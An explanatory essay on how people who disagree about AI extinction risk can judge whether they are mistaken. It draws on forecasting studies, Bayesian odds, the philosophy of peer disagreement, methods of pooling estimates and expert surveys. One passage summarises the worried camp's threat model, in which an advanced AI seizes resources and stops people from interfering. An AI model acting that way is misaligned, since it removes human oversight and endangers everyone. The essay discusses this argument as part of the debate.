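# How people who disagree about AI extinction risk can tell whether they are the ones who are mistaken

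## The dispute and the ways of being mistaken in it

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity this century run from 0.1% or less to more than 50%. Informed people hold views at both ends, and long discussion does little to bring them together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were unconvinced spend eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and debating. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the unconvinced group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

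The two groups' figures probably can't both be good readings of the same evidence. Members of either group who wonder whether they are the ones mistaken can't wait until 2100 to find out, so they need to know what kinds of mistakes to look for.

Some of the disagreement between any two people may come from using terms differently. Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe also includes a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The 2023 study defined collapse as world output below a trillion dollars a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. Global catastrophe has a much lower threshold, usually defined in forecasting studies as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI and a 12% chance of a catastrophe.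 Two people may therefore appear to disagree when one is estimating the chance of catastrophe and the other the chance of extinction.

### What the two camps believe

Rosenberg and colleagues called the worried group "concerned" and the unconvinced group "skeptics". The labels are a little misleading, since many of the sceptics also considered themselves concerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups also agree that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

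They disagree about what happens next. The concerned point out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They expect AI to speed up its own development, so that systems far beyond human ability follow soon after systems that match it. Many goals such a system might have would give it reason to seize resources and stop people from interfering, and nobody yet knows how to make sure its goals are harmless. The median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045.

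The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They expect some tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and businesses to take years to adopt what laboratories invent. They think that few of the goals an AI might have would call for killing everybody, that doing so would be hard, and that people would react to the first serious harms. They also see the world as more resilient to catastrophe in general than the other side does, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which draws on an interview with Karger. Their median date for the displacement of humans was 2450.

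### Three mistakes

A person in this dispute can be wrong about what happens. For example, someone who expects humanity to reach 2100 unharmed is wrong if it does not.

A person can also hold a probability that the evidence does not support, whatever happens afterwards. A doctor who tells an otherwise healthy woman with a cold that she has a 50% chance of dying within the week has made this mistake, even if she dies in a traffic accident that week.

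A person can also be more certain of a figure than their own reliability justifies. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. If you had to name a single probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because a third of the visible faces have one. But the three unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower number Belief and the upper one Plausibility. The gap between them measures ignorance about the die rather than the randomness of the roll.

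Lohn then takes the concerned group's starting figure of 25%. One expert might reach it with no ignorance, having weighed all the evidence and found that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. Another might have evidence worth 0.1% for catastrophe, evidence worth 0.3% against, and 99.6% ignorance. The ratio of evidence for and against is one to three in both cases, so both experts answer "25%", but the second should expect their estimate to change a lot once they have more evidence. Lohn concedes that these quantities are as hard to get from people as probabilities are, and that different rules for combining experts' answers give different results. The distinction between a well-informed estimate and a poorly informed one holds without the arithmetic, and it matters for both camps. Rosenberg and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over so many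 decades. Most research on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that are settled within two years.

The outcome will provide little evidence of who was mistaken. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 20% chance thinks it four times as likely that none will happen, so if humanity is well in 2100, the outcome they thought more likely has occurred. Weather forecasters can be checked because they make thousands of forecasts, and it should rain on about a fifth of the days they give a 20% chance of rain. This century happens only once. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the 0.12% forecast, but if it were extinction, nobody would be left to check. The study's definition also includes a collapse that some people survive, but confirming one would take a million years.

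### How strong the evidence would have to be

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far a piece of evidence should move someone. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. In that form the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, where there is one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. It raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a probability of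 3/7, or about 43%. A test that came back positive equally often for both groups would have a ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged.

The concerned group's 20% is also odds of 1 to 4. The sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, so the concerned group's odds are about 208 times the sceptics'. To move from the sceptics' figure to the concerned group's, a person would need evidence about 208 times as probable if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe as if it is not. Moving the other way would take equally strong evidence against a catastrophe. One positive result on Yudkowsky's test multiplies the odds by only 3. Four independent positive results would multiply them by 81 and five by 243, so a sceptic would need five to reach the concerned group's figure.

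New evidence would not close the gap if both camps read it the same way. Suppose they agreed that some event was 208 times as likely if the world was heading for catastrophe as if it was not. The sceptic would go up to 20%, but the concerned person would go from 20% to about 98%, and their odds would still differ by a factor of 208. Their percentages would draw close only if evidence piled up until both were near 0 or near 100. They could come together sooner if one of them discovered that they had misjudged the evidence they already had, or had started from the wrong odds. People in both camps therefore have good reason to check their own thinking as well as follow the news about AI.

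Survival to 2100 would do little to settle the dispute. Someone who puts the risk of extinction by then at 0.12% gives survival a probability of 99.88%, while someone who puts the risk at 20% gives survival 80%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.25, so an onlooker who had thought the two forecasts equally good would then favour the sceptic's by only about 5 to 4.

How far apart the camps are also depends on what one asks them. Rosenberg and colleagues put several other questions to the same people, and the median answers give these factors:

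| What AI causes | Concerned | Sceptics | Factor between the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being, by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of those same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

Part of the dispute is therefore about speed. The concerned place most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. Another part is about whether a disaster would kill everyone. But the two groups' probabilities for the death of most of humanity also differ by a factor of 47, which is too large a gap to come only from doubts about whether AI could reach the last survivors. The near-agreement in the bottom row may be misleading, because the row combines extinction with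 misery, so two people can reach similar totals while fearing different things.

### Inside view and outside view

Someone planning a new kitchen can add up the days each job should take and arrive at four weeks. They are then taking the inside view, which means reasoning from the particulars of the case. They can also ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and hear that it was ten weeks. This is the outside view, which means starting from how often or how fast things happened in a group of similar past cases, called a reference class.

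In the 2023 study, the sceptics relied on the outside view. They noted that people have often predicted that a technology would transform the world, and that the world usually changed gradually or hardly at all. The concerned relied on the inside view and argued from how AI systems work and what goals they might develop. One of them told a sceptic that reference classes are less useful in this field than they usually are in forecasting. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned thought it was that humans will go on living alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

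But neither camp uses only its favourite method. The concerned appeal to a reference class when they cite the fate of the large mammals, and sceptics take an inside view when they list everything that would have to go wrong before everyone died. Participants also cited the Industrial Revolution and the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and a person who takes the outside view gets a different starting figure from each. A concerned participant thought that these differences should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points". That seems right, and it counts most against people whose figures are closest to 0 or 100%.

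Roughly, the outside view gives a person's starting odds, and the inside view gives evidence that changes them. A persuasive argument multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which depends on how often people would produce an equally persuasive argument if there were no danger. Sceptics think this would happen often, since many-step theoretical arguments have a poor record, so they put the ratio close to 1 and the argument barely moves their odds. The concerned treat sound-looking arguments as much rarer in a safe world. Neither group in the study had measured how often people produce such arguments when there is no danger.

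### A small risk and a negligible one

Believing that a risk is small is different from deciding that it can be ignored. The philosopher Huw Price thinks that public debate about AI confuses the two. His example is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) responds with a rule from ordinary safety work that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

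Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied parts of its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven people aboard died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed estimated the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that threatens all eight billion people, Price proposes a stricter standard. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept.

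The sceptics' median forecast of 0.12% is some 12,000 times higher than that limit. Even the lowest forecast that any of them held at the end of the study, one in a million, is ten times higher. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure covers a single flight and the forecasts cover everything AI might do until 2100, but the median forecast is far enough above the limit to allow for this difference.

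Price considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone could forbid anything by describing a terrible enough result. He grants that the point is reasonable but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply holds for estimates of 20% and 0.12%, but it would be much weaker against the participant whose estimate at the start of the study was one in a billion.

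None of this shows which probability is right, and Price says that he is not taking a side. His argument concerns how bad each kind of error would be. An emergency department admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is so much worse than wasting a night in a hospital bed. The doctor who admits such a patient has lowered the probability at which she will act, without raising her estimate that he is having a heart attack. Price does ask people who dismiss the risk whether they have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong. That is a fair question about overconfidence, and people who are concerned about the risk can ask it of themselves too. But the size of a loss is not evidence that it will happen. Someone can accept all of Price's argument and still put the risk at 20% or 0.12%. One of the sceptics in effect accepted it, writing that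 a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

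## What another informed person's disagreement should do to your confidence

When a well-informed person reaches a very different answer from yours, at least one of you has probably made a mistake, and it may be you. Their disagreement is higher-order evidence, which means evidence about how well you have reasoned rather than about the question itself. For example, if you use a surveyor's readings to estimate the height of a hill and then learn that the surveyor had not slept for two nights, you have gained higher-order evidence about how reliable the readings are.

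When one person in a disagreement knows far more than the other, they can usually keep their view, and the other person should usually move towards it. Philosophers have concentrated on the harder case of epistemic peers, who are about equally well informed and about equally likely to be right.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill equally with four friends. He calculates in his head that each person owes $43, and one of his friends gets $45. The two have done these sums together for years. They usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither feels more certain than usual. Christensen concludes that he should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal probability, rather than settle on $44, which neither of them had any reason to believe.

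Views of this kind are called conciliationism, and the best known is the equal weight view, on which you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends it with an example in which you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose that whenever you disagreed about the winner, you could be 70% confident that you were right. After 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and you could conclude that you were the better judge without having learned who won any of the races. Elga thinks this is absurd. The example does seem to show that you can't regard someone as your equal and also favour your own judgement over theirs, but it doesn't settle whether any particular person is your equal.

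The philosopher Richard Feldman concluded that peers who disagree should suspend judgement. That advice suits a juror choosing between guilty and not guilty better than it suits a forecaster. Kelly points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that an atheist and an agnostic can't meet halfway by both becoming agnostics, since the agnostic would not have moved. An agnostic who gives God's existence a 50% chance and an atheist who gives it 10% would both move to 30% if they weighted their views equally. In the dispute about AI, the typical member of each camp puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 below 50%. If suspending judgement meant going to 50%, both would end up more worried than either was before.

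### Which grounds for dismissing a peer are fair

Christensen can't conclude that his friend slipped up just because he got $43 and she got $45, since she could use the same argument against him. Conciliationists exclude this argument with a rule called independence, which requires you to leave out the reasoning behind your own answer when you judge how far to trust someone who disagrees with you.

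You may still use anything you would have accepted as a sign of error before either of you considered the question. Elga gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you already expected her to be the mistaken one in 80% of your disagreements on hot days, you can be 80% confident of your answer when you disagree on a hot day. In the same way, a concerned person may discount a sceptic who has never read the arguments for danger, and a sceptic may discount a concerned person who has heard only one side. But neither may discount the other just for giving a probability that seems wrong.

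Christensen tests the rule on a case where his friend says each share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. He argues that he can dismiss this answer without breaking the rule, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and his friend has evidently not done it. Elga adds that if your friend finds your answer just as ridiculous as you find hers, and in past cases of mutual disbelief each of you has had to back down about half the time, then you are again equally likely to be right. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute find the other side's figures ridiculous, so their disbelief isn't evidence for either side.

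Sceptics who start from a very low probability of catastrophe can't ignore disagreement on that ground alone. In another of Christensen's examples, a lottery has a million tickets, and each ticket carries three numbers that the holder must add up. You add the numbers on a friend's ticket and conclude that she has lost, but she adds them and concludes that she has won. Before doing the sum you were 99.9999% sure that she had lost. You should now be far less sure, because one of you has added wrongly and it could as easily be you. But a slip in addition would rarely produce exactly the winning number, so your friend's claim is strong evidence that she has won. If faulty arguments for catastrophe are common, as sceptics suspect, a peer's being persuaded by such an argument is much weaker evidence that it is right.

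### Reasons to stand firm

On a steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, holds that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly may do so, and that this may even be the only reasonable response. The person who judged the evidence correctly in the first place can keep their opinion, and the other should change theirs.

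Kelly argues that people form beliefs from evidence, so anyone who counts both the evidence and the belief counts the evidence twice. He also imagines two worlds that contain exactly the same arguments about a philosophical puzzle. The experts are evenly split in one world and happen to agree in the other. Kelly thinks a student who has studied the arguments should be equally confident in both. This reasoning has some merit for AI, where the balance of opinion depends partly on who chose to study the subject.

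Christensen replies that the student in the divided world has something extra, a sign that a mistake she always knew was possible may actually have happened. In his version of the restaurant case, 17 brilliant calculators all get $45. An ordinary diner who got $43 would be grossly irrational to stay just as sure of it, even if it were correct. He also imagines a doctor who works out a dose and then learns she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such sums wrong. She must have someone check the dose, even if she is among the other 1%. These examples seem decisive against ignoring peers altogether. Kelly's rule is also weak in practice, because people who have misjudged the evidence think they have judged it well, so both sides of a dispute would stand firm.

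Kelly later gave up this position for what he calls the total evidence view, on which you weigh the original evidence together with the fact that you and your peer read it differently. Croce explains in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that, on this view, a peer's disagreement always counts for something. If the original evidence strongly supports your belief, you need to move only a little toward your peer's view. If it is weaker, the two opinions matter more and you may have to move halfway.

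Other philosophers defend standing firm by appealing to self-trust, and Croce includes David Enoch among them. Everyone has to rely on their own faculties to form any belief, and if it is reasonable to trust your careful judgement before you hear from a peer, perhaps it is reasonable to keep trusting it afterwards. On this view, it is a mistake to treat yourself and your peer as two thermometers showing different temperatures, because you can't step outside your own judgement to check it.

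Christensen answers with an example of two equally good weather forecasters who are about to study the same data. Before they start, both would say that if they disagree, each is equally likely to have made a mistake. Both also know that they will find their own reasoning convincing. If one then puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, each will feel they reasoned well, but they both expected that feeling, so it can't show which of them made the mistake.

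People also have evidence they can't pass on. Peter van Inwagen, who holds firm political and philosophical views that equally able people reject, suspects he has some insight he can't communicate. An engineer who works with AI systems every day may have a feel for them that no document conveys, and a forecaster who has watched many alarms come to nothing may have a similar feel for alarms. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) notes that the other person can have private evidence too. In Feldman's example, two people with equally good eyesight look out a window, and one sees the dean standing on the lawn while the other sees nobody. Each has an experience the other lacks, and both should become less sure.

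### When the parties disagree about what counts as evidence

Unlike the restaurant friends, who agree about how to do arithmetic, the two camps in the AI dispute disagree about how to reason. The concerned rely more on the inside view and the sceptics more on the outside view. Christensen describes a closer parallel, in which two doctors examine the same patient and know the same facts. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The doctor who cares more about simplicity gives the simpler theory a 65% chance, and her colleague, who cares more about fit, gives it 35%.

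Perhaps two doctors who reach opposite conclusions are both being reasonable. Christensen finds this hard to accept when much depends on the answer. Suppose one doctor favours the simpler theory, which calls for an excruciating treatment. She can hardly prescribe it while admitting that her colleague's opposite conclusion has just as much support. She should either think her colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move towards her colleague's view.

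Kelly describes a milder case. You give a hypothesis a 70% chance, someone with the same evidence gives it slightly less, and each of you considers the other's figure perfectly reasonable. Kelly asks why either of you should change. Anyone who says you should will probably have to accept the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence. Kelly finds this less plausible the more finely one measures confidence. But even if the evidence allows a small range of reasonable figures, that range would not include both camps' figures, 20% and 0.12%, whose odds differ by a factor of about 208. Christensen points out that if two opinions are far enough apart, the gap is itself evidence that at least one of them is outside the reasonable range.

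Under the steadfast and total evidence views, both sides of such a dispute would keep roughly the confidence they started with. On the steadfast view, which Kelly held earlier, whoever weighs the evidence properly should keep their confidence, and each side thinks it has weighed the evidence properly. On the total evidence view, how far to move depends on how strong the original evidence is, which is what the two sides disagree about. A concerned person who finds the theoretical arguments strong will move a little, and so will a sceptic who finds them weak.

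The equal weight view could greatly change both camps' confidence, provided they can assess each other without using the standards they disagree about. They might compare how long each has studied the subject, or how well each can explain the opposing case. If they can find nothing neutral to compare, they can't apply the view. Elga (2010) concedes in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that the view also gives incoherent advice when the dispute is about how to handle disagreement.

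### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 Robert Aumann, who worked on the mathematics of games, proved that two people can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event if three conditions hold:

- They are rational, in the sense that both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- They have common priors, which means that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had any evidence.
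- Their present probabilities, called posteriors, are common knowledge. Each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

For example, Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that a die rolled out of sight shows either a 3 or a 4. Ann is told only whether the number is in the lower half (1 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 6). Ben is told only whether it is at most 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets. The die shows 1, so Ann hears "lower half" and gives a probability of 1/3, while Ben hears "at most 4" and gives 1/2.

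They tell each other their figures. Ben learns nothing from Ann's, because she would have said 1/3 for either half. Ann learns from Ben's that the number is at most 4. If her hint had been "upper half", she would now know that the number was 4 and would say 100%. Instead she repeats 1/3. Ben can then work out that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so he changes his figure to 1/3. He adopts Ann's figure, rather than one between hers and his, because he could infer what she knew from her answers.

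The general proof uses the same idea. Once both figures are common knowledge, we can sort the results that Ann and Ben's common knowledge leaves possible into groups, one for each hint Ann might have had. She must give the same figure in every group, or her figure would not be common knowledge. Her figure is therefore also the probability of the event across all these results. Sorting the same results by Ben's possible hints shows that his figure is the probability across all of them too. Since they started with the same probabilities, the event has only one probability across these results, so their figures must match.

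Common priors are the condition that most clearly fails in the AI dispute. Participants in the 2023 study had heard each other's reasons at length, so not knowing what the other side thought can explain only part of the gap. A prior, in Aumann's sense, includes both a starting probability of catastrophe and how probable every possible piece of evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not. Kelly says that assuming common priors therefore amounts to assuming that people already agree about what any evidence would show. People who share their evidence and still disagree don't meet that condition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, also single out the assumption of common priors as a problem for applying the theorem to real disputes.

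The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have questioned whether rational people can have different priors at all. Suppose you learn that your starting odds came from your temperament, and that a different temperament would have given you the other camp's odds. To keep yours, you seem to need a reason to think that your temperament is a better guide to the truth. Hanson argues formally that people who agree about where their priors came from can't rationally have different ones. Elga likens the equal weight view to Hanson's condition, since both depend on what you would think before the disputed reasoning begins.

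This seems right as a demand for an explanation, but it may be too strict as a demand for proof. Christensen mentions a person who expects the future to be unlike the past. Nobody can refute such a person without assuming what they deny, yet they are unreasonable. So a prior may be better than its rivals even if its holder can't prove this without assuming something the other side rejects. But people in either camp can believe this about their own prior.

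### What meeting in the middle means

Two people who agree to give each other equal weight still have to combine their figures. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. Multiplying 4 by 832 and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 58, which is a probability of about 1.7%. Both results lie in the middle, but on different scales:

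| Method | Result | Concerned group's odds | Sceptics' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 10% | Fall by a factor of 2.2 | Rise by a factor of 93 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | Fall by a factor of 14 | Rise by a factor of 14 |

The second method uses odds because the geometric means of the probabilities don't add up to 100%. They would be 1.5% for catastrophe and 89.4% for no catastrophe, which leaves 9.1% unaccounted for.

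The better method depends on why the two people differ. If one of the figures is right and you have no idea which, the ordinary average is correct, since half of 20% plus half of 0.12% is about 10%. If instead both people are reading the same evidence imperfectly, and each is as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is the natural choice because it lets such errors cancel.

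When two people combine their evidence, the right estimate is sometimes higher or lower than both of their original estimates. Suppose two forecasters both start at a 50% chance of rain, read independent instruments, and each arrive at 80%. Each reading multiplied the odds by 4, so together they multiply the odds by 16, which gives a 94% chance of rain.

The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both camps see evidence that is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Averaging their probabilities and then updating gives 25%, while updating first and then averaging gives 22%. The geometric mean gives 4.9% in either order, which is a point in its favour, but it also gives great influence to anyone with an extreme estimate. If the sceptic's estimate were one in a billion, its geometric mean with 20% would be about one in 63,000, whereas the ordinary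 average would still be 10%.

The choice of method makes little difference in the philosophers' examples because they use moderate probabilities. Kelly's atheist and agnostic would meet at 30% by one method and 25% by the other. Elga warns that the equal weight view does not in general mean simple averaging. Anyone who plans to compromise should therefore choose the method before calculating the answer.

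Neither group in the 2023 study came close to equal weight by either method, since both medians moved only slightly.

### Who counts as a peer

They may have had a reason for moving so little. Kelly defines peers as people who have the same evidence and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Under Elga's stricter definition, you count someone as a peer on a question only if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a person who is very confident that the planet is warming and considers a friend an equally good judge of the question. He expects her to agree, so he thinks that if she disagreed, there would be a 95% chance that she was the one who was mistaken.

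Elga's main example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be less reliable than she is on that question. Under the equal weight view, she therefore doesn't have to move her confidence halfway toward Beth's.

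Beth also disputes Ann's views on the linked questions, so one might object that Ann should set those aside too. Elga replies that Ann would then lose so much of her moral and political outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgement. Without one, she could not use the equal weight view to decide how much to change her mind.

The risk of extinction from AI depends on other disputed questions, such as how fast AI might improve itself, whether people could stop a dangerous system and how resilient the world is. Someone who thinks a sceptic is wrong about all of these has some reason to doubt the sceptic's estimate of the risk. But the sceptic can say the same about them, so neither learns who is mistaken. This reasoning can also become circular. If people mainly count as peers those who share their views on these questions, their peers will usually agree with them about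 extinction too, and they may mistake that agreement for independent support.

The two camps still have more in common than Ann and Beth do, since both expect powerful AI this century. Elga accepts that when people share much of their outlook, each may have to give the other's view considerable weight. He thinks most people defer far less than they should.

Without an agreed test of competence, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports five from the philosopher Alvin Goldman: how experts argue for their view and answer their rivals, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials or other experts' assessments of them, the interests and biases that might affect them, and their track record. All five are imperfect guides to the risk from AI. Agreement counts for less when people have learned from one another, and nobody has a track record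 of predicting human extinction. The way someone argues may be the easiest sign to use, since a person who can state the other side's case in terms that side accepts has at least understood what they reject.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a stranger's opinion still deserves attention when these signs settle nothing. It draws a comparison with body weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you should act as you would if their weights were equal. Croce likewise thinks it reasonable to treat someone whose competence you can't judge as a peer. This seems the better rule for a newcomer with no firm views on the linked questions, because Elga's reason for discounting opponents is available only to people who have already worked through those questions. Even for them, it is only as good as their answers.

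### Modesty and self-trust

In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis took the strong position that you should give your own judgement no more weight than an impartial outsider would. If many people are at least as well placed as you are, he argued, your view should count as only one among many, however convincing your reasoning feels to you.

Agreement among many people is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. If 11 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If 10 of them copied the eleventh, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. Elga accepts that if 99 of your peers have each assessed a question independently, their opinions should far outweigh yours. But many people who study the risk from AI have read the same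 authors and discussed them with the same colleagues, so counting how many of them agree overstates the evidence their agreement provides. The same is true of sceptics who rely on the same few historical comparisons.

Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the AI dispute, argued against this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks how far to defer to others depends on whether they have strong incentives to get the answer right. The price of a widely traded share is very hard to outguess, because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. But a central bank can keep a bad policy for years, because nobody who spots the error can profit from correcting it. Yudkowsky's example was the Bank of Japan, whose policy he thought was too tight.

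By this standard, expert opinion about AI and extinction deserves less deference than a share price, since nobody can profit from correctly forecasting extinction. But this doesn't show that anyone's own reasoning is better, because a person thinking alone about extinction gets no more feedback from events than the experts do. Yudkowsky's argument allows people to disagree with a consensus, but they still need some sign that they are good at judging this kind of question.

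Deferring also requires knowing whom to defer to. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral researcher avoids relying on personal judgement because other people know more and have thought about the subject for longer, and because the researcher's own view keeps changing with whatever they have just read. But safety researchers chose their field partly because they were worried, and many other experts have clearly not considered the arguments they reject. The researcher puts the chance that AI will match or exceed humans at the relevant tasks within 10 to 40 years at 5% to 95%, and the chance that catastrophe follows if it does at 0.1% to 95%. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range from 0.005% to 90%, which includes both camps' medians.

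The post describes a useful way to narrow such a range by looking for points that one side's experts concede to the other. The researcher found that many sceptics accept much of what concerned people claim, and raised the estimates as a result. A sceptic could likewise look for what concerned people concede.

People can defer to others without giving up their own thinking if they keep two estimates of the risk. Lewis distinguishes what seems true to you on your own judgment from what you believe all things considered. You might write down your own estimate before you look at anyone else's, then decide how much weight the other opinions deserve, and act on the combined estimate.

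Reporting your own impression separately from the view you reach after weighing other people's opinions also helps others avoid counting the same opinion more than once. Suppose three people's own impressions of a risk are 20%, 1% and 1%, which average about 7%. The first announces 20%. The second averages this with her own 1% and announces 10.5%. The third averages both announcements with his own 1% and also announces 10.5%. A newcomer who averages the three announcements gets nearly 14%, almost twice the average of the three impressions, because the first person's opinion has influenced all three announcements. If everyone had reported their own impressions, the newcomer would have got about 7%. Keeping the two separate also lets a researcher pursue an unpopular idea without claiming more certainty than the evidence allows. Christensen accepts that inquiry may go better when people defend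 a variety of answers, though he does not think this makes overconfidence rational.

The choice between the two figures matters most when one person can act without the others' consent. Bostrom and colleagues model a group whose members all want what is best and disagree only because they make random errors in judging a plan. Suppose any of four members can carry out a plan alone, and the plan's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. There is about a 50% chance that at least one member will mistakenly think the plan is beneficial and go ahead. If plans are equally likely to be good or bad and their effects are usually moderate, each of the four should act only when the benefit looks at least as large as one standard deviation of the errors. The same caution applies to a company that alone believes its AI system is safe to release, and to someone who alone believes that only a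 drastic step can prevent a catastrophe.

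## What surveys of experts show and whom they leave out

Several groups of researchers have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the median answers range from below 1% to 25%. But the researchers asked very different people about different events.

### The main surveys

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI to the same group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel started with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. It also has about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members were asked how likely AI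 was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and again assuming that by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the University of Queensland and MIT that questioned 272 experts in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They included risk managers from financial firms, staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers, according to the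 MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study listed 24 risks, and each expert judged how much harm those within their expertise would do by 2030.

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in the field of existential risk asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people let them publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so it also covered pandemics and nuclear war.

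The older Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Teams of experts and superforecasters made forecasts, argued about them and competed for prizes. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median forecasts for extinction by AI. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Who answered | Event | By | Assumption | Answer |
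|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | AI with dangerous capabilities causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
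| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | None | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | None | 0.38% |

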